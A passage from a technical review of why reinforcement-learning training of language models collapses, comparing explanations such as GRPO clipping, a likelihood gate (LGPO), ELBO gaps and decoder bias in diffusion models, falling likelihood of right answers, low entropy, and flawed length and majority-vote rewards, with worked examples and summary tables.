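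GRPO uses the importance ratio both as a weight and to decide when to clip. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on Countdown with each batch split across two updates, setting the weight ρ to 1 while keeping the clip made almost no difference over 300 steps, but keeping the weight and removing the clip made training unstable. Three related methods did not need the weight either. One of them, Dr. GRPO, also did not need the clip, and its final reward was 0.73 without it and 0.74 with it.

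Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 0.88 in Dr. GRPO and 2.65 in GRPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller updates reduce the need for clipping.

With only one update per batch, the importance ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect. In this setting, GRPO's reward on Countdown rose for a while and collapsed within 800 steps, and the policy ended far from the starting model. A smaller model trained on mathematics also degraded sharply late in its run.

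| Updates per batch | GRPO on Countdown | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | collapse | 800 steps |
| 2 | stable | 500 steps |
| 8 | stable, final reward 0.72 | 400 steps |
| 16 | stable, final reward 0.66 | 800 steps |

The run with 16 updates learned less than the others but did not collapse. It should have failed first if drift within a batch were the main danger. The runs with two and eight updates are too short to rule out a late failure.

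It is less clear that the missing clip caused the collapse. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a batch, but the limit resets with each new batch, so it can't directly prevent slow movement over hundreds of steps. Even with two updates per batch, the clip can act only on the second, because the ratio is 1 at the first.

Training-inference mismatch is a serious alternative explanation for collapse. In the VeXact experiments, making the training and inference programs match exactly prevented a collapse in a model trained with one update per batch and no clip. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the old probabilities in the trainer, so their runs could contain the same mismatch. Repeating their one-update run with training and inference programs that produce bitwise-identical results would show whether it needs a clip when there is no mismatch.

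### A gate on confident responses

In Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), Zhang and colleagues replace the clip with a rule that works at any number of updates. LGPO drops a response if the average log-probability of its tokens under the current policy is above −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.86. For example, it drops a response with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, which averages −0.06, and keeps one with 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, which averages −0.28.

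The remaining responses enter an ordinary policy gradient with no importance ratio. With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable on both tasks where GRPO failed. With a small KL penalty instead (coefficient 0.001), GRPO still collapsed at around step 900. No other coefficient was tested in that setting, but a stronger penalty did stabilize a related objective that has neither a ratio nor a clip.

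Their argument for the gate is a theorem about how much a distribution must change when one probability changes by a small amount δ:

smallest possible KL divergence ≈ δ² / (2p(1 − p))

Lowering a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.49 distorts the policy by at least 0.0002, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 distorts the policy by about 0.005, some 25 times as much. On this account, updates to near-certain tokens distort the policy most.

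But a gradient step changes the model's scores, so it doesn't move every probability by the same amount. A score change of Δ moves a probability p by about p(1 − p)Δ. The resulting divergence is about p(1 − p)Δ²/2, which is 25 times *smaller* at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam largely ignores the scale of the gradient, so the probabilities of high-probability tokens can still move. However, Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it can't restore the influence of high-probability tokens that share a batch with uncertain ones. Their argument is strongest late in training, when the model assigns almost every token a probability near 1, which is also when the one-update runs failed.

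The ablations on Countdown are more persuasive than the theorem.

| Change to the gate | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the same share of responses at random | collapse within 100 steps |
| Drop confident responses only if their advantage is positive | collapse |
| Apply the gate only some of the time | collapse, sooner when the gate applies less often |
| Also drop responses with a typical token probability below 0.6 | stable, reward 0.71 instead of 0.72 |
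| Loosen the threshold | early collapse |
| Tighten the threshold | lower reward, then instability |

Random dropping fails, so the gate doesn't work just by shrinking the batch. The second row shows that confident responses with a negative advantage are dangerous too, and they account for most of what the gate removes from the gradient. The gate covered 24.7 percent of all training tokens. About half of these had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing to the gradient, 45 percent had a negative advantage, and 6 percent had a positive one.

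The last row does not fit the explanation well. If confident responses alone caused the collapse, dropping more of them should be at least as safe. A strict gate may leave so little data that the updates become noisy, but that would be a second cause.

Mismatch doesn't easily explain the gate's success either. The sampler and trainer assign the most similar probabilities to confident tokens, so the gate removes the responses on which they differ least. The gate also keeps entropy higher than GRPO does, which could be how it helps. The experiments cover models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

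### When the ELBO separates from the log-probability

Diffusion models have a problem of their own that remains at a ratio of 1. Training changes the ELBO of a response, while the purpose is to change its probability:

ELBO = log-probability − D

D is the gap between an answer's log-likelihood and its ELBO, and is never negative. *A Variational Lens to RL in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update can lower the ELBO of a wrong answer either by making the answer less likely, which improves the policy, or by widening the gap, which does not.

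The earlier two-token response shows how this can happen. Its token probabilities multiplied to 0.20 in one order and 0.05 in the other, so its true probability was 0.125 and its ELBO was the logarithm of 0.10. Suppose an update changes the two products to 0.24 and 0.01. The true probability is still 0.125, but the ELBO falls to the logarithm of 0.049. The ELBO now makes the wrong answer look about half as likely to the trainer, although the model would produce it as often as before.

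*DiPOD* calls the resulting failure double drift, because the gradient becomes inaccurate along with the ELBO. A simple model suggests how the gap could cause its own growth. Near its minimum, a smooth gap is approximately D = ½hz², where z measures how far the model is from a tight bound and h is a constant. For a response with advantage A, a step of size μ along the ELBO gradient multiplies z by 1 − μAh. If A is negative, this factor is above 1, so the gap grows faster the larger it already is. Responses with positive advantage shrink the gap at a corresponding rate, so whether it grows overall depends on which responses dominate.

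The clearest demonstration uses a model small enough that everything can be calculated exactly. *Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart*, an earlier version of the same work, describes the model, which has six parameters and writes two tokens, each A or B. The rewards are 0.8 for AA, 0.7 for BA, and 1 for AB and BB. At the start, the ELBO equals the log-probability for every output.

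The researchers ran 1,500 gradient steps with exact gradients instead of sampled ones, so estimation noise could not have caused the results. FPO, which uses the ELBO in place of the log-probability, opened a substantial gap between the two on AA, one of the two outputs that started with below-average rewards. SPG opened a smaller gap. Both gaps stayed below 0.2, so the ELBO understated the probability of AA by less than a fifth. The experiment shows that the gap can grow, but not that it destroys a policy.

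The remedy adds a small amount of ordinary diffusion training on the model's own rollouts:

update = average of ( policy gradient + β × gradient of the ELBO )

For FPO, this is the same as adding β to every advantage. The language experiments set β to 0.05, so the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in the earlier group of four would become +1.78 and −0.53. A change this small can still matter because the original advantages add up to zero. If every response had the same effect on the gap, the contributions from the original advantages would cancel, and the added term would narrow the gap. On fresh rollouts, the log-probability part of the added term averages to zero, leaving only the part that narrows the gap.

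The table shows accuracy in percent on LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256-token responses, without and with the added term.

| Base method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 → 83.2 | 36.6 → 37.0 | 12.5 → 75.4 | 6.9 → 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 → 84.9 | 37.8 → 40.0 | 52.0 → 80.1 | 25.1 → 97.6 |

The reward curves were also steadier. SPG has no importance ratio, so its improvement can't come from controlling one. This is good evidence that something other than the ratio can cause instability. It is weaker evidence that the cause is the gap, since *DiPOD*'s main experiments measure the gap only in the two-token model. The added term also softens the penalty on wrong answers, which may explain the improvement instead. *DiPOD* notes that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and its proof of steady improvement assumes that the model closes the gap almost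 completely before each round of policy updates. The version used for language models takes a much smaller step toward closing it.

### Rollouts from a different decoder

*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second bias. The ELBO averages over random orders of filling in tokens, but in LLaDA and similar models the order is usually determined during decoding, for instance by keeping the tokens with the highest confidence and remasking the rest. If the decoder always used the first order in the two-token example, it would produce the response 20 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. Rollouts therefore come from a different distribution than the one the ELBO describes, even when the weights are identical and the computed ratio is exactly 1. The autoregressive counterpart is training-inference mismatch, which causes the bias behind objective-level hacking.

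Their method, Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation, gives each response a target instead of a push. For a masked copy of the response, it minimizes

( log(new probability / old probability) − ψA )²

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to the hidden tokens and ψ sets the strength of the update. (A further term can keep the model near a reference.) With ψ = 1, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 should become 0.56 times as likely. If it has already fallen below that, the loss pushes it back up. A policy gradient would keep lowering it for as long as the trainer reused the rollout.

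On Dream-7B, the best version averaged 91.4 percent on Sudoku and 83.5 percent on Countdown, compared with 71.8 and 66.8 percent for ESPO. Gains on LLaDA were smaller, and Tang and colleagues report more stable reward curves there.

These results don't isolate the effect of the bias, because the squared loss also limits each update and never exponentiates a noisy estimate, and either change could stabilize training by itself. Tang and colleagues cite other work for the claim that bias can cause a collapse, including that of Zhong and colleagues, whose explanation is mainly about noise. Training the same model with rollouts from a random-order decoder would remove this particular bias without changing the rest of the algorithm.

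### Penalties that make right answers less likely

Penalizing a wrong answer can harm the right one in any model that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, a rare wrong token 0.1 and a common wrong token 0.8. A step of size 1 that penalizes the rare wrong token changes the scores as follows:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
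|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.1 | 10% | 5.7% |
| Rare wrong | −0.9 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Common wrong | +0.8 | 80% | 92.2% |

The step raises the right token's score, but its probability falls by almost half because the score of the already likely token rises more. GRPO normally offsets this by rewarding right answers in the same group, but problems start when the penalties outweigh those rewards.

The research on negative gradients and on search agents described earlier calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* argues that the effect can reinforce itself. The likelihood of right and wrong responses first stagnates, then declines faster and faster until training collapses. The decline speeds up because less likely tokens have larger gradients, which move the policy further and can make its responses even less likely.

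The proposed remedy is a penalty that applies only when the likelihood of a response falls. If the penalty stops the collapse, that is evidence that the falling likelihood helps cause it, although the penalty also limits policy drift. The runs used GRPO, so they don't rule out that the importance ratio also contributed.

This account seems to place the danger in responses that have become unlikely, while the likelihood gate seems to place it in responses that are almost certain. On Countdown, also dropping the unlikely responses made no difference to stability, which counts against falling likelihood as the cause there. However, such responses were rare, and a search agent has more ways to produce strange text because it continues from documents it did not write. Both accounts attribute much of the damage to negative advantages. A policy could also pass through both stages, first becoming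 too certain and then breaking down when it is penalized for the answers it was certain of.

### Starting with too little entropy

In the *Ring-lite* experiments, models with longer imitation training began reinforcement learning with lower entropy and collapsed earlier. This may be because a model that is nearly certain of every token produces many responses that the likelihood gate would drop. Plain GRPO trains on those responses, so many of its updates would be the kind that Zhang and colleagues found harmful.

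Low entropy also makes the groups less useful. If a model solves a problem 50 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong and so give no signal. At 95 percent, about two thirds of the groups are all right, and only the remaining third determine the update. The same happens at 5 percent, with groups that are all wrong. Entropy and success rate are different, since a model can be certain and wrong, but long imitation training could push the success rate on many problems toward one of these extremes.

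The Ling Team responds by choosing the starting checkpoint by its entropy instead of its test score, and by fixing the number of tokens in each update so that changes in response length can't alter the update's size. Comparing two starting models with the same amount of imitation training but different entropies would test whether low entropy itself causes the collapse.

Low entropy doesn't always come before a collapse. In the LongCat runs, entropy rose as training failed. In the 16-update experiment, ordinary GRPO ended with higher entropy than LGPO (2.21 versus 0.80) and lower reward (0.66 versus 0.76). The healthy level of entropy depends on the task, and either a rise or a fall can be a warning.

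### Rewards that cause the collapse themselves

Sometimes the optimizer works correctly but the reward favors the wrong behavior, as with length penalties on wrong answers. Suppose a trainer subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens in a wrong answer, and a group consists of four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without the penalty, all four rewards would be equal and the group would contribute nothing. With it, GRPO's advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

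Making the penalty 100 times smaller gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If shorter reasoning leads to more groups without a right answer, the pressure to shorten it grows. The brevity reward described earlier shows how far a model can shorten its reasoning at the expense of its answers.

Majority-vote rewards can reinforce a model's mistakes. They give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common answer in its group, so they need no answer key. If five of eight rollouts give 398 for 17 × 24 and three give the correct answer, 408, training makes 398 more common and therefore more likely to win the next vote. Once all eight agree, the advantages are zero and the policy stops learning from that prompt. The training reward is perfect at that point, so this is a collapse in accuracy and entropy but not a reward collapse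 as defined here.

### Where these accounts could join the loop

Several of these mechanisms can reinforce themselves without the importance ratio. Once the gap in *DiPOD* has opened, it grows faster on bad responses. As likelihood falls, the gradients that reduce it get larger, and the two faulty rewards strengthen the behavior they favor. Low entropy could also reinforce itself if confident updates made the policy more confident. The decoder bias pushes updates in a wrong direction at every step, but Tang and colleagues give no reason for it to grow.

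Some of these mechanisms could also feed the loop through importance ratios. A widening ELBO gap would add estimation noise if it made estimates from different maskings differ more. Falling likelihood would contribute to gradient spikes and, in autoregressive models, also increase the mismatch. Any mechanism that moves the policy abruptly would add to policy drift, provided the trainer still has updates to make on the same batch.

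Low entropy and short responses should at first weaken the loop, because confident tokens have smaller errors and short responses accumulate fewer of them. If a run collapses with short, confident responses and ordinary importance ratios, the cause is therefore probably something else.

The table sets the accounts side by side. The interventions are those that helped in at least one experiment, except where marked as proposed.

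| Account | Early sign | Intervention | Observation that would refute it as the cause of a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy importance ratios | falling effective sample size, more frequent gradient spikes | cap every ratio and normalize the weights | the same collapse when accurate estimates keep the noise small |
| Training-inference mismatch | growing difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities | identical arithmetic in both programs | the same collapse with bitwise-identical programs |
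| Updates on confident responses with no active clip | a growing share of near-certain responses, movement away from the starting model | LGPO's likelihood gate | the same collapse with the gate in place |
| ELBO gap | ELBO falls on wrong answers that the model still produces as often | train on the ELBO of the model's own rollouts | no growth in the gap before the collapse |
| Decoder bias in diffusion models | responses appear much more or less often than their estimated probability implies | match a target for each response, as in GDSD | the same collapse with a random-order decoder |
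| Falling likelihood of right answers | log-probability of known right answers stagnates, then declines | penalize drops in likelihood (proposed) | steady likelihood of right answers until the reward falls |
| Penalties on wrong answers | common wrong answers gain probability when rare ones get a penalty | drop confident responses with negative advantages along with the positive ones | the same collapse when only right answers contribute |
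| Low starting entropy | near-zero entropy at the first step, many groups with equal rewards | choose a starting checkpoint with higher entropy | equally early collapse from a high-entropy start with the same imitation training |
| Length penalty on wrong answers | wrong answers shorten first | remove the penalty from wrong answers (proposed) | the same collapse with a reward for correctness alone |
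| Majority-vote reward | agreement rises while accuracy on known answers falls | use an answer key (proposed) | the same fall in accuracy with verified rewards |
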